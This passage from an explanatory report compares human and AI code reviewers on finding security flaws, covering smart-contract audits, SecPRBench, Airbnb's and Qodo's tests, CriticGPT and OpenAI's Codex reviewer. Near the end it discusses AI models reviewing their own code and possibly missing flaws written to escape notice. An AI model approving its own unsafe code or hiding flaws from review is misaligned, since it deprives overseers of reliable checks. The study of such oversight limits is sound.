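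Across all eight audits, the agents together found 32 of the 61 flaws, or 52%. The Sui audit, which contained 28 of the flaws, has a large effect on this figure. Without it, the agents found 23 of 33, or 70%.

The agents also found 16 serious flaws that the auditors had missed.

| Severity | In the human reports | Also found by at least one agent | Found only by agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
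| Critical | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| High | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 | 14 |
| All serious flaws | 61 | 32 | 16 |

The last column shows how incomplete a human report can be as ground truth. At least 77 serious flaws were present, so the human auditors' recall was at most 61 ÷ 77, or 79%. For medium flaws it was at most 39 ÷ 53, or 74%. On average, an agent's ten most severe findings for an audit included 4.5 flaws from the human report and 1.1 new serious ones. The agents rated the rest as minor.

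The agents did worst on medium-severity flaws, which made up 24 of the 29 flaws that no agent found. Mansouri says these misses tend to involve business logic, accounting and the project's own specification. Critical and high-severity flaws may be easier to recognize because their effects are more dramatic, though there were only 22 of them.

Dedaub ran each agent only once, so some of the gap between agents, or between June and the autumn, could be chance. Pooling the agents' results makes them look stronger than any single agent a client might use. If any of the eight reports were public, newer models may have been trained on them. Dedaub sells audits, so it benefits from Mansouri's conclusion that AI can't yet audit a contract alone. But publishing 16 serious flaws that its own auditors missed doesn't serve that interest, which makes this part of the result more credible. Those auditors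 worked before Dedaub used AI, so the test doesn't measure the combination of human and AI review that the firm now sells.

### An AI auditor in a live contest

A live contest avoids two of these problems because no report exists yet for a model to memorize, and the organizers check every submission, including any flaw that only the AI found. *Shuttle* tested LucidScan by entering it in a public contest that ended in November 2026. The contest had a $50,000 prize pool, and 896 researchers submitted findings.

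| Severity | Confirmed flaws | Found by LucidScan | Recall | Rank among contestants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 8 | 6 | 75% | Tied for 1st |
| Medium | 64 | 28 | 44% | Tied for 2nd |
| Low | 151 | 24 | 16% | 3rd |
| Informational | 229 | 16 | 7% | Tied for 6th |

LucidScan found six of the eight high-severity flaws, and no contestant found more. One of the six was a flaw that only 13 of the 896 researchers reported. The organizers accepted 78 of LucidScan's 84 submissions, a precision of 93%. It finished third overall and won $1,136. This result is much stronger evidence than a high EVMbench score, because the contest measured both recall and precision on code whose flaws nobody had yet published.

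The precision partly reflects the team's own filtering. Before submitting anything, the team removed duplicates and findings outside the contest's scope, and checked the rest with a working proof of the attack. The 75% recall is uncertain because it is based on only eight high-severity flaws, which gives a 95% interval from about 41% to 93%. Over all severities, LucidScan found 74 of 452 confirmed flaws, or 16%, although its developers had optimized it only for flaws of medium severity or above. The confirmed list is probably more complete than one audit team's would be, but it may still omit flaws that nobody found.

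Outscoring individual contestants also doesn't show that LucidScan could replace a contest. Contestants can choose which parts of the code to read, so many may not have tried to find every flaw. Together they found the two high-severity flaws that LucidScan missed. Some contestants may have used AI themselves, so the ranking doesn't compare AI with unaided people. Several of the paper's authors work for the audit firm CertiK. The paper doesn't name the contest, so outsiders can't check the result against the public leaderboard.

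An AI auditor did much worse in an earlier contest. *SPECA* describes an agent that reviewed Ethereum's client software, the programs that run the network, rather than smart contracts. The organizers accepted 17 of its 54 submissions (31%), none of which was of high or medium severity. Of the 37 rejected submissions, 21 relied on assumptions about trust or scope that contradicted the contest's rules. LucidScan may have done better partly because its team checked for scope before submitting, it used newer models, and it reviewed a different kind of software.

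## LLM reviewers tested on real code changes

Outside smart contracts, a reviewer usually sees a pull request, which is a proposed change to an existing program. The reviewer gets a diff (a list of the lines added and removed) and can also read the rest of the code before deciding whether the project should accept the change. This is a narrower job than an audit because the diff shows where to start, but a change can also be dangerous because of code it doesn't touch.

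Building the ground truth requires tracing each flaw to the change that introduced it, because a security advisory typically names only the change that fixed it. Several earlier tests avoided this step by undoing all or part of the fix and presenting the result as a new change. Such a diff centers on the lines the fix repaired, so it points to the flaw more directly than the original change did.

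### Tracing a flaw to the change that introduced it

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, used the original changes. Their test, SecPRBench, has 265 tasks from nine widely used programs in C, C++ and Rust, including the Firefox browser and the OpenSSL encryption library. Each task centers on one known vulnerability that developers fixed between January 2025 and June 2026.

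To build a task, an AI agent read the public security record and the fix, then wrote a reference explanation of the flaw. It next searched backward through the project's history for the change that introduced the flaw. This search often goes wrong because the last person to edit a faulty line may only have reorganized the code, so the researchers checked the agent's answer by running the same attack input on three versions of the program.

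| Version | Result that confirms the tracing |
| --- | --- |
| Just before the suspected change | The flaw doesn't appear |
| With the suspected change | The flaw appears |
| With the suspected change and the later fix | The flaw doesn't appear |

If the flaw already appears in the earliest version, the suspected change didn't introduce it. If it still appears after the fix, the researchers have no repaired version for comparison. Unrelated crashes and timeouts don't count as evidence.

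Automatic checks, mostly of this kind, confirmed 217 of the tasks. People judged the other 48, which included flaws that depend on timing and are hard to reproduce. In seven of those, the change was a failed repair of an older flaw. For example, a developer of the SQLite database added a check for 30 bytes of data where the program needed 46, so the flaw survived. Running the code like this is uncommon in research on code review. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 104 papers and lists the limited use of such checks as a major gap.

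The AI reviewers received the diff, its author's description and the program's code, but no project history or web access. The public fixes could still have been in their training data, as with EVMbench. The researchers could compare recall on older and newer flaws for five models, and they found no clear difference.

### A flaw outside the diff

One task comes from Wasmtime, which runs programs in a portable format called WebAssembly. These programs keep some of their data in numbered tables, which they can define themselves or import. A developer changed the Wasmtime routine that fills a table to expect table numbers that count only the tables a program defines. But Winch, one of Wasmtime's compilers, still passed numbers that counted imported tables too.

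Suppose a program imports one table and defines another. Winch numbers the two together from zero, so the defined table is number 1, but the new routine counts only defined tables, so the same table is number 0. When Winch calls the routine to fill table 1, the routine tries to find a second defined table, which doesn't exist. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-34946*, the mismatch let a valid guest program crash the host. OSV's *CVE-2026-34946* (2026) rates the flaw as medium, at 5.9 out of 10.

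A reviewer can't find this flaw from the diff alone, because the outdated code in Winch didn't change. They have to look up which other parts of Wasmtime use the altered routine and check what each one passes to it.

SecPRBench's judge, Claude Opus 5.5, first writes three to six conditions that separate the target flaw from similar ones, such as what triggers it and which safeguard is missing. It then checks whether any of the reviewer's findings meets those conditions and whether the flaw is present in the code under review. In the Wasmtime task, a report gets credit if it explains that the mismatched numbers can lead to the wrong table. A general warning that the same call might go out of bounds gets no credit, even though it identifies the right location.

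A developer who investigated the vague warning might find the real mistake, but they might also just add a bounds check and leave the wrong numbering in place. The root-cause match may still seem harsh on that warning, but a location match would score the two reports equally.

### Right file, wrong explanation

Yang, Yang and colleagues tested eight models. The last column of the table gives the share of each model's misses in which it flagged a file involved in the flaw but described a different problem.

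| Model | Recall | Recall on memory errors | Recall on logic errors | Misses with the right file but the wrong problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 84% | 70% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 82% | 67% | 62% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 86% | 63% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 86% | 62% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 69% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 70% | 43% | 54% |
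| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 69% | 44% | 56% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 40% | 19% | 61% |

The differences among the top four are small enough to be due to chance. As on EVMbench, scores here also go out of date quickly. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found.

The eight models missed a flaw 779 times in total, and in 68% of these cases they had flagged the right file for the wrong reason. If flagging the right file were enough, average recall would rise from 63% to about 88%. The best evidence in the study against scoring by location comes from repaired versions of every change, which the models also reviewed. Scoring by location would have credited them with finding the flaw in about 75% of these reviews, even though it was no longer there.

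The 68% doesn't mean the models nearly found those flaws. The diff almost always includes a file involved in the flaw, so flagging such a file is easy, and only about half of these reports named a relevant function. The figure also depends on the judge's decisions, which the researchers didn't recheck for this group as a whole.

Some of those decisions are close. In one task, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left a request pointing to memory that the program would later free. GLM 5.3 identified the request's dependence on the connection's memory but reported a leak, meaning that the program would never free that memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers tried as a second judge, accepted this report. Opus rejected it, and the researchers agreed with Opus.

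The two judges agreed on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. The researchers checked 50 decisions by hand and sided with both judges in all 25 cases where they agreed and with Opus in 21 of the 25 where they didn't. Opus also judged its own reports, but replacing it with Sonnet changed only seven of those results, three in Opus's favor and four against.

### Flaws that all eight models missed

Together, the eight models found 242 of the 265 flaws and missed 23. If their misses were independent, the chance that all eight would miss a given flaw would be the product of their miss rates, or about 0.02%, and the expected number of flaws missed by all eight would be 0.05. Part of the excess is probably due to some flaws being harder than others for any reviewer to find. Yang, Yang and colleagues note that shared training data, errors by the judge or overly strict reference explanations could also contribute,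 and their data can't separate these causes.

The old method of estimating how many flaws remain from the overlap between two reviewers is unreliable when both miss the same flaws. GPT-6 Sol found 202 flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol found 148, including 144 that both found. The tagging formula multiplies the two totals and divides by the overlap, which gives 202 × 148 ÷ 144, or about 208 flaws in all. The two models had already found 206 between them, so the formula implies that about two were left, but 59 known flaws remained. Both models come from the same company, and less similar reviewers might give a better estimate, but the 1977 report on seeding did predict an underestimate.

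Logic errors account for 13 of the 23 flaws that no model found. Average recall was 51.5% on logic errors and 73.1% on memory errors, such as reading past the end of a buffer. About a third of the logic errors came from V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, which was the hardest project for the models. Outside V8, every model still did worse on logic errors, by 4 to 22 percentage points. Recall also fell as explanations involved more files, from 69.6% for one file to 38.5% for five or more. This decline held among changes of similar size.

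AI reviewers have similar difficulty outside security. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes with ordinary bugs from 98 open-source projects. Six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and reported something about it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In a task from the testing tool Selenium, a condition contradicted both a comment in the code and the author's description of what it was supposed to do, and every model accepted it.

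The same team also tested 800 changes from two large private repositories, where recall was up to 25.5% lower than on the public projects. The models can't have trained on the private code, so familiarity may have helped them on the public code. But only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the public ones. The team estimates that this difference alone explains about a fifth of the gap.

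### Airbnb's test on its own vulnerabilities

Public vulnerabilities may not resemble those in a particular company's code. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested three models on flaws from Airbnb, where both of them work. The flaws came from bug bounty reports, tests by outside security firms and reports by Airbnb's own engineers. All were natural flaws that had been confirmed and fixed.

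The researchers created two tasks. In one, the model reviewed the change that introduced a flaw. An AI system proposed the likely change and one of the researchers confirmed it, which yielded 40 examples. They left out flaws that took several changes to create, such as vulnerable code that only a later change made reachable. In the other task, the model searched a snapshot of the code from just before the fix. To confirm each example, an AI judge had to detect the flaw in this snapshot but not in the version after the fix, and 49 examples passed. This check is weaker than SecPRBench's because it didn't require running the code.

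GPT-5.5 judged all the reports and gave a report credit if acting on its findings would have substantially reduced the known flaw. This rule is more practical than SecPRBench's because the report doesn't have to match a reference explanation.

| Model | Flawed changes found (of 40) | 95% interval | Flaws found in snapshots (of 49) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 21 (52.5%) | 37.5–67.1% | 30 (61.2%) | 47.2–73.6% |
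| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 (32.5%) | 20.1–48.0% | 35 (71.4%) | 57.6–82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 (17.5%) | 8.7–32.0% | 18 (36.7%) | 24.7–50.7% |

GPT-5.5 led on code changes and Sonnet 4.6 led on snapshots. The researchers read the models' step-by-step records to find out why. Sonnet searched widely, which helped when it had to explore existing code. It reliably found one well-known type of dangerous function call by searching for it. In three snapshots, GPT-5.5 opened a file containing such a call and reported nothing.

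On code changes, GPT-5.5 was better than Sonnet at identifying what an attacker could do. In one case, both models identified code that bypassed a permission check. Sonnet described it as an unconventional approach, while GPT-5.5 explained that anyone could use it to perform a privileged operation on behalf of any user.

Opus 4.7 often stopped too soon. It opened no files and reported no problems on 12 of the 40 changes, typically when the diff was very small. It looked at about three times as much on the snapshots, and its recall doubled.

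These explanations are plausible, but the change in ranking could still be partly chance. GPT-5.5's lead of eight flaws over Sonnet on the changes has a p-value of 0.07, which means a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the two models were equally good. Sonnet's lead of five on the snapshots has a p-value of 0.29. The researchers made seven comparisons like these and, after correcting for that, considered only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus on changes reliable. They don't report a test of Sonnet against Opus on the snapshots, but the same method gives a p-value of about 0.0006. The data therefore support ranking Opus 4.7 last, but don't establish which of the other two was better at either task. Each model also ran only once per example, and GPT-5.5 judged its own reports.

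The researchers then had an AI study the misses and revise the instructions. GPT-5.5's score went from 21 to 23 of the 40 changes and Sonnet's from 13 to 12, differences too small to show that the revision had any effect.

### Instructions to avoid false alarms

The models reviewed changes under the same instructions that Airbnb used in production. They had to report only problems that the change introduced, leave out listed types of finding, and prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm. These rules suit a tool that developers see every day, but they also give a model a reason to report nothing when it is unsure. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet returned an empty report on 74% of the flawed changes they missed, and Opus on 90%.

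The instructions for snapshots required a full audit and included examples of vulnerabilities. Under these instructions, Sonnet reported at least one problem in every snapshot where it missed the known flaw. Both sets of instructions excluded findings with a confidence below 0.7, so that rule can't explain the difference. But the task also changed, so Airbnb's results don't show how much of the gap in recall the instructions caused.

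SecPRBench compares general and security-specific tools on identical code changes. GPT-5.6 Sol found 55.8% of the flaws with a general coding tool and the researchers' own instructions, but 47.5% with Codex Security, OpenAI's product for security reviews. Codex Security returned an empty report for 21 of the 31 flaws that the model found only with the general tool. Anthropic's security tool instead raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes the tool completed. Opus also reported more findings with this tool, 8.4 per change instead of 2.5. Both results are consistent with the idea that reviewers who report fewer findings catch fewer flaws, but the tools differ in more than their instructions.

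Yang, He and colleagues isolated the effect of the instructions better. They gave four models the same changes and the same tool, with one of two sets of instructions. The tool's standard instructions encourage models to report only important findings, while the other set encourages comprehensive reviews. The table averages their results for bugs that people caught before and after accepting the change. Recall counts only the top five findings in each review.

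| Model | Recall, important findings only | Recall, comprehensive | Findings per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 64.1% | 2.8 → 4.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3% | 62.7% | 3.1 → 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 60.2% | 2.4 → 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% | 71.2% | 6.3 → 10.0 |

With the comprehensive instructions, three models gained about five percentage points, and Opus 5, the strongest, gained nothing. It may have had less to gain because it already filed more findings under the standard instructions than the others did under the comprehensive ones. These effects are much smaller than the jump from 12% to 54% when Braz and colleagues told human reviewers to look for security problems. But those reviewers' initial instructions didn't mention security, whereas the models were already looking for bugs under the standard instructions.

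### Precision and authorship

SecPRBench, like EVMbench, measures recall but not precision. With Anthropic's security tool, Opus 5.5 found 20 more of the target flaws overall but filed about 1,500 more findings, or roughly 77 for each additional target. Nobody checked whether the extra findings were real flaws, so the results can't show whether the gain in recall was worth the extra findings.

The repaired versions of the changes don't solve this, because the judge credits a model with finding the target flaw only if the flaw is present. On repaired code its answer should always be no, even when a model wrongly reports the flaw that the fix removed. The judge never credited a model on a repaired version, but that doesn't show that the models raised no false alarms.

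Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also say that their test measures only recall. In one snapshot, the known flaw exposed private messages. Sonnet did not find it but reported missing permission checks in five related parts of the same service. The test counted the review as a miss, even though these may all have been real flaws.

Neither study separates code written by people from code written by AI. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri cite the growing volume of AI-assisted code as a reason to test AI reviewers, but they don't record who or what wrote the 40 changes. Their recall figures, like SecPRBench's, therefore cover an unknown mix of the two.

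### Defects injected into pull requests

Seeding flaws would avoid the work of tracing old ones. Qodo, which sells an AI code reviewer, took this approach in a public test. *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review* describes how an LLM planted defects in 100 pull requests that open-source projects had already accepted. The resulting list had 580 issues.

| | SecPRBench | Airbnb | Qodo |
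| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the flaws | Public security records | Private security records | Mostly planted by an LLM |
| Size | 265 flaws | 40 changes and 49 snapshots | 580 issues in 100 changes |
| A finding earns credit if it | Explains the root cause | Would lead a developer to substantially reduce the flaw | Describes the issue accurately and gives the right location |
| A finding that isn't on the list | Doesn't affect the score | Doesn't affect the score | Counts as a false alarm |

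The altered code can't have been in a model's training data, and Qodo could also calculate precision. People checked the altered changes and added any issues they noticed that had not been seeded to the list. If a tool reported an issue they had missed, that report would still count as a false alarm, as in SCABench.

Qodo's overall score is also a poor measure of security review. The LLM planted one to three functional bugs in each change, at most 300 in total, so at least 280 of the 580 issues are not functional bugs. Qodo separately planted violations of the projects' coding rules, which probably make up most of the remainder.

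Qodo's own product came first, with an F1 score (a single number that combines precision and recall) of 60.1%. Qodo also designed and ran the test, so someone else needs to confirm the ranking. In *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, DeepSource argues that outsiders can't reproduce the scores because the list of planted bugs isn't public, and that nothing shows the bugs resemble real ones. DeepSource competes with Qodo, but Qodo itself concedes in *AI code review benchmarks* that planted issues may not match the defects developers naturally write.

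Two other studies compared planted and natural bugs directly. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), the best model's F1 score fell from 0.847 on planted bugs to 0.066 on real pull requests. Much of this drop may come from the test itself. The real diffs were over 20 times as long, and a program built the answer key by marking as a bug any code that a bug fix had removed or changed. Fixes often include unrelated tidying, so a model could lose points for not reporting harmless code.

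*RTLReviewBench* (2026) has a fairer comparison, although it concerns code for designing computer chips. Twelve models reviewed the same designs containing either real mistakes that LLMs had made while writing the code or planted bugs that typically changed a single symbol. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%), so a test that used only planted bugs would have understated the miss rate for real bugs by about two thirds. The models also rejected the correct version of the same designs more than a fifth of the time.

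## How AI-written code differs from human-written contracts

The tests on real code changes didn't record whether a person or an AI had written the code, so they can't show whether reviewers do equally well on both. Recall could be lower on AI-written code because language models make different kinds of mistakes than people do, or because the same mistake is harder to spot in a model's code.

A different mix of mistakes would be enough to change a reviewer's score. On SecPRBench, the average model found 73.1% of memory errors but only 51.5% of logic errors. A reviewer with those rates would find 62% of the flaws in human-written code if half were memory errors and half were logic errors. If AI-written code had four logic errors for every memory error, the same reviewer would find only 56%. A tester who knew both mixes could correct for this, but only if recall on each type of flaw didn't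 depend on whether a human or an AI wrote the code.

### OpenAI's test of its Codex reviewer

The most direct evidence comes from *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025), which describes the AI reviewer OpenAI built into Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer comments on pull requests and can search the rest of the code and run it. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every one inside the company.

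The researchers tested the reviewer, then based on the model GPT-5.1-Codex, on issues in OpenAI's own code that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. Some of the issues were in code written by people and others in code written by Codex. The reviewer consistently found a higher share of the issues in the human-written code, and its recall fell faster on Codex's code when the researchers reduced the amount of computation it could use. A company with many AI-written changes has a reason to limit the computation used for each review, but this result suggests that doing so hurts reviews of those changes more than reviews of human-written ones.

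The test can't show why recall differed. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that AI-written code may be harder to check, but they don't report matching the two sets of issues by type or severity. The list of issues also leaves out anything the earlier AI reviewer missed, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. OpenAI has since released several models, and the gap may be different with those.

Data from everyday use point weakly in the same direction. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer has so far remained "similarly effective" on both. But the 46% and 53% response rates are closer to precision than to recall, because they leave out flaws that drew no comment. They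 measure even precision only roughly, since an author may ignore a correct comment or abandon an AI-written change instead of fixing it.

### Flaw rates in AI-written code

Most of the available flaw rates come from models that are now at least two years old. For *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), Fu, Liang and colleagues searched GitHub for files whose comments or project descriptions credited an AI tool. The 2025 version of their study covers 733 Python and JavaScript files, mostly from 2022 and 2023. In 672 of them, the tool was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. They ran static analysis tools on the files, checked the warnings by hand and confirmed security weaknesses in 200 files (27.3%).

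This sample includes only code whose developers chose to mention the AI, and most of it came from small projects with few users. It also has no matching set of human-written files, so the 27.3% doesn't show that AI-written code is less secure than human-written code. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which Copilot was less prone than human developers to introduce vulnerabilities.

The 200 files had 628 weaknesses of 43 types. The most common type, at 18%, was using random numbers that an attacker might be able to predict. This is dangerous in a password-reset link but harmless in most games, and about 16% of the Python files were for games. Attackers couldn't exploit all of the weaknesses, which also included code that never runs and function calls with the wrong number of arguments.

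Any rate based on static analysis also depends on how many flaws the tools miss. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had people check 1,080 programs that GPT-4o wrote for 108 tasks. They found that 39% of the programs had the specific flaw their task tested for. CodeQL, one of the tools Fu and colleagues used, found only 34% of the flawed programs, with a precision of 67%. Another tool, Semgrep, found 54%, with a precision of 52%.

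Semgrep's overall result looked much better. It classified 60% of the programs as secure, close to the human figure of 61%. But it missed nearly 200 flawed programs and raised about as many false alarms, so the errors canceled out. A scanner can therefore get the flaw rate roughly right and still misclassify more than a third of the programs.

The 39% is also a poor estimate for ordinary AI-written code. The tasks came from collections designed to test for common vulnerabilities. The human reviewers looked only for the flaw each task targeted, so a program they labeled secure could still have had a different flaw.

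### Different models, similar mistakes

In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to write the same three scripts for office workers: one to collect product information from websites, one to send emails and one to sort files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then reviewed the nine scripts and reported vulnerabilities in all of them.

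The number of vulnerabilities Claude Code reported means very little, because the researchers told it to list no more than five per script and it listed exactly five every time, for a total of 45. Nobody checked these findings by hand or tried to exploit them. Each model wrote each script only once. The paper lists the ChatGPT model as GPT-4o.

After Claude Code merged duplicate findings, 17 types of vulnerability remained. Nine appeared in code from all three models and 14 in code from at least two. For example, all three file-sorting scripts took the destination folders from a settings file without checking them, so anyone who could edit that file could send files elsewhere on the computer. Some of this overlap may arise because Claude Code, the reviewer, looks for the same well-known problems in any script. But Kahn and Hastings cite a much larger study by Tihanyi and colleagues, in which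 more than 62% of C programs written by nine models had vulnerabilities and the same types recurred across models.

If this pattern holds, recall on AI-written code is harder to estimate, because many of the natural flaws in a test could be copies of a few mistakes. The usual interval would then be too narrow, as it is for copied seeded flaws.

### How these flaws compare with contract flaws

The table compares some of the weaknesses in Fu and colleagues' files with the closest flaws that SolidiFI or MuSe planted in contracts.

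| Weakness in AI-written code | Share of the 628 | Closest flaw planted in contracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable random numbers | 18.2% | Timestamp dependence, loosely |
| User input can become part of the program's code | 9.9% | Any user can choose whose code the contract runs |
| User input can add code to a web page | 9.6% | None |
| User input can change a command to the operating system | 6.2% | None |
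| Poor control over who can do what | 2.1% | Unchecked send; misuse of `tx.origin` |
| Ignored return value | 0.6% | Unhandled exception; discarded return value |

The flaws that scanner tests plant most often are rare or absent in the AI-written code that Fu and colleagues studied. Their list doesn't include re-entrancy or integer overflow, the latter partly because Python's integers can grow to any size. The flaws used in experiments on human reviewers of Java code are a closer match. Fu and colleagues found 27 cases of SQL injection, 16 passwords written directly into the code and three uses of weak encryption methods, all of which resemble flaws that Braz and colleagues asked people to find.

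Much of this difference comes from what the programs do rather than who wrote them. Websites and contracts can each have flaws that the other can't. Comparing AI-written contracts with human-written ones would better isolate the effect of AI authorship.

*Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (Do, Sohrabi and Ul Hassan, 2026) tested Solidity contracts written by ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet for a broad set of known vulnerabilities. The contracts were syntactically correct and complete, but they frequently had severe flaws that attackers could exploit. This suggests that the textbook flaws in scanner tests are still relevant to AI-written contracts, though a check for known types may miss mistakes in a project's own business logic. No published study appears to compare reviewers' recall on AI-written and human-written contracts.

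Research on AI-written code also tends to use very small programs. Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, points out that most evaluations use isolated functions or snippets, or have no tests that can confirm a security flaw by running the code. Cheng's dataset has three complete web applications for managing courses, with functional and security tests. Complete programs can have flaws that arise only from how several files interact. These may be harder to find, since recall on SecPRBench fell as explaining a flaw involved more files.

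### Bugs inserted into ChatGPT's code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested reviewers of AI-written code on both seeded and natural flaws. OpenAI relied on people to rate ChatGPT's answers during training, but they often overlooked mistakes, so the team trained an AI critic to help them. The models are obsolete, but few other studies of AI-written code have used both kinds of flaw.

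Paid contractors added subtle bugs to short pieces of code that ChatGPT had written, mostly in Python. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review, and these descriptions became the ground truth. The researchers asked the contractors to favor bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts, which made the test harder than a random sample of bugs would have been.

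Contractors then ranked several reviews of the same code. The researchers trained one model to predict these rankings and used its predictions to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Most of the training code contained inserted bugs.

The natural bugs came from ChatGPT's answers to other programming tasks. An earlier rater had given each answer a low score and explained a clear problem with it.

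| | Inserted bugs | Natural bugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who made the mistake | A contractor, in ChatGPT's code | ChatGPT |
| How the bug got on the list | The contractor recorded it | An earlier rater noticed it |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| Difficulty for human reviewers | Harder | Easier |
| How often raters preferred the model's review to a person's | More than 80% | 63% |

The human reviewers in the comparison came from the same group of contractors. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and look things up. CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the human reviewers' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and to the difficulty of some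 bugs. They also say some people could surely have beaten the models.

CriticGPT's smaller lead on natural bugs doesn't show that it was worse at finding them. The percentages in the last row measure raters' overall preference between reviews, not the share of bugs found. The sample of natural bugs also favored people because it included only bugs that a person had already noticed.

CriticGPT's training gives a better reason for concern. Compared with ChatGPT, CriticGPT did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A developer who trains a reviewer on seeded flaws could therefore raise its test score while making it more likely to ignore some natural flaws. The researchers improved results on both kinds of bug by generating many reviews and using a score that rewarded quality and length to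 choose one.

Seeding also had benefits. Raters agreed more often on whether a review had caught a specified bug than on whether it was thorough. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 rather than people judged that comparison.

The models' reviews also contained far more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than the human reviewers' did, though CriticGPT's contained fewer than ChatGPT's. People who edited CriticGPT's reviews reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone, and they wrote more thorough reviews than people working without it. Models that reported more nonexistent bugs also tended to find more real ones.

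In another experiment, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second person read its review and checked the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's quality. Without a critic's help, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. But they show that human raters had missed natural flaws that a critic could help them find.

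Critics were much less useful on natural errors in hard programming problems. The researchers had ChatGPT attempt each problem many times until they had one working and one failing solution. People then had 20 minutes to choose the working solution without running the code. Reviews from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted bugs were quite different from natural LLM errors and suggest training models to insert more realistic ones. Qodo and others have since used LLMs to plant flaws. Planted flaws may still be easier to find than natural ones, as they were in *RTLReviewBench*.

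Trębacz and colleagues say that CriticGPT influenced OpenAI's Codex reviewer, but that CriticGPT itself was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. It read one short piece of code at a time. When the Codex team gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

### When the same model writes and reviews

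In OpenAI's system, the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. If the model can't identify a function as unsafe, it may use that function and then approve it in review. This could explain why the Codex reviewer had lower recall on Codex's own code. But that code could also have been harder for any reviewer to review, and Trębacz and colleagues report no results from another company's model on the same changes.

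The CriticGPT experiment doesn't settle this either. CriticGPT and ChatGPT both started from the same version of GPT-4, so CriticGPT was reviewing code from a closely related model. But people had inserted the bugs it caught so well, and a model could catch bugs that people put in its code and still overlook its own mistakes.

Firouzi and Ghafari's programs offer some evidence on natural mistakes. GPT-4o had already criticized and revised each program before people checked it, and 39% still had the target flaw. The programs were secure 64% of the time when GPT-4o's criticism named specific problems in the code, and 56% of the time when it gave only general advice such as "use secure functions". Specific criticism may not have caused the difference, because GPT-4o may have been more specific on topics it already handled well. The study doesn't report how many flaws there were before the revisions,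 so the share GPT-4o caught is unknown.

Fu and colleagues tested how well Copilot's chat assistant could repair 295 weaknesses in code that Copilot had written. They varied the instructions but kept the code the same.

| Instruction to the assistant | Weaknesses fixed |
| --- | --- |
| The standard "fix" command | 19.3% |
| Find out whether there is a security weakness and fix it | 31.8% |
| Fix the weaknesses in these warnings from static analysis tools | 55.5% |

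The assistant did much better when it received the warnings, so part of its difficulty was noticing the flaws. Even with the warnings, it failed to fix 44.5% of the flaws. This is only loosely a test of self-review, because the assistant ran on GPT-4, which may not have been the model that wrote the code. The researchers also used the same static analysis tools to decide whether a fix had worked, and those tools miss many flaws.

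None of these studies shows that a model favors its own code. Showing this would require comparing how a model treats similar flaws in its own code and in code from another source, while other reviewers check whether one set is harder. Using a model from a different company may help, but it doesn't guarantee an independent opinion, since all eight models in SecPRBench missed some of the same flaws. A reviewer with high recall on accidental flaws may also have lower recall on flaws that someone wrote to escape notice.

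### Audits and everyday changes

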